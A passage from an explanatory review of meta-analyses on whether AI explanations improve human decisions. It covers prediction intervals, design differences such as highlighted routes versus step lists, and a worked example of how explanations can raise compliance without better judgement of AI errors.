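An average close to zero can mean that explanations rarely matter, or that some help and others harm. In the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, effects ranged from −0.55 for if-then rules about reoffending to 1.36 for similar examples in a task about insulin doses. The confidence interval describes only the average, so they also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so adding an explanation to a new system could have anything from a medium-sized harm to a fairly large benefit.

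Haag's larger collection was more consistent. Removing five unusual results left the average at 0.10 and eliminated most of the variation that chance could not explain. This suggests that most of the explanations tested had small effects on accuracy.

Those exceptions may be the most useful results for a designer, but broad categories obscure why they worked. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route reduced overreliance, but a written list of the same steps did not. An analysis that records only whether people saw an explanation would put both in the same group. So even the 2024 finding is weak evidence against a design that makes errors easy to check.

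### Better performance without better judgement

These meta-analyses pool scores for task performance, which can rise even when people get worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Suppose people answer yes/no questions with an AI's help. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 80% and 60%. They accept more of both kinds of answer but are no better at telling them apart, yet the explanation's measured effect on performance depends on how often the AI is right. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points and ignores the small-sample correction.

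| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 58% | 56% | −0.2 |

A meta-analysis of these three experiments would show a small average benefit with a lot of variation, even though people changed their behaviour in the same way each time.

Greater compliance may also explain the most favourable result in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison. In the insulin experiment, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often, on a measure that counted right and wrong advice alike. Only one of the nine articles in the meta-analysis reported that people got any better at telling good advice from bad. Haag also notes that accuracy does not measure whether people's trust is well calibrated.

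Pooling trust ratings would not solve this problem. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust. A later review of 229 experiments, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, in widely varying ways.

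A meta-analysis of calibrated reliance would need to pool relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but Raees and Papangelis found few experiments that reported both.
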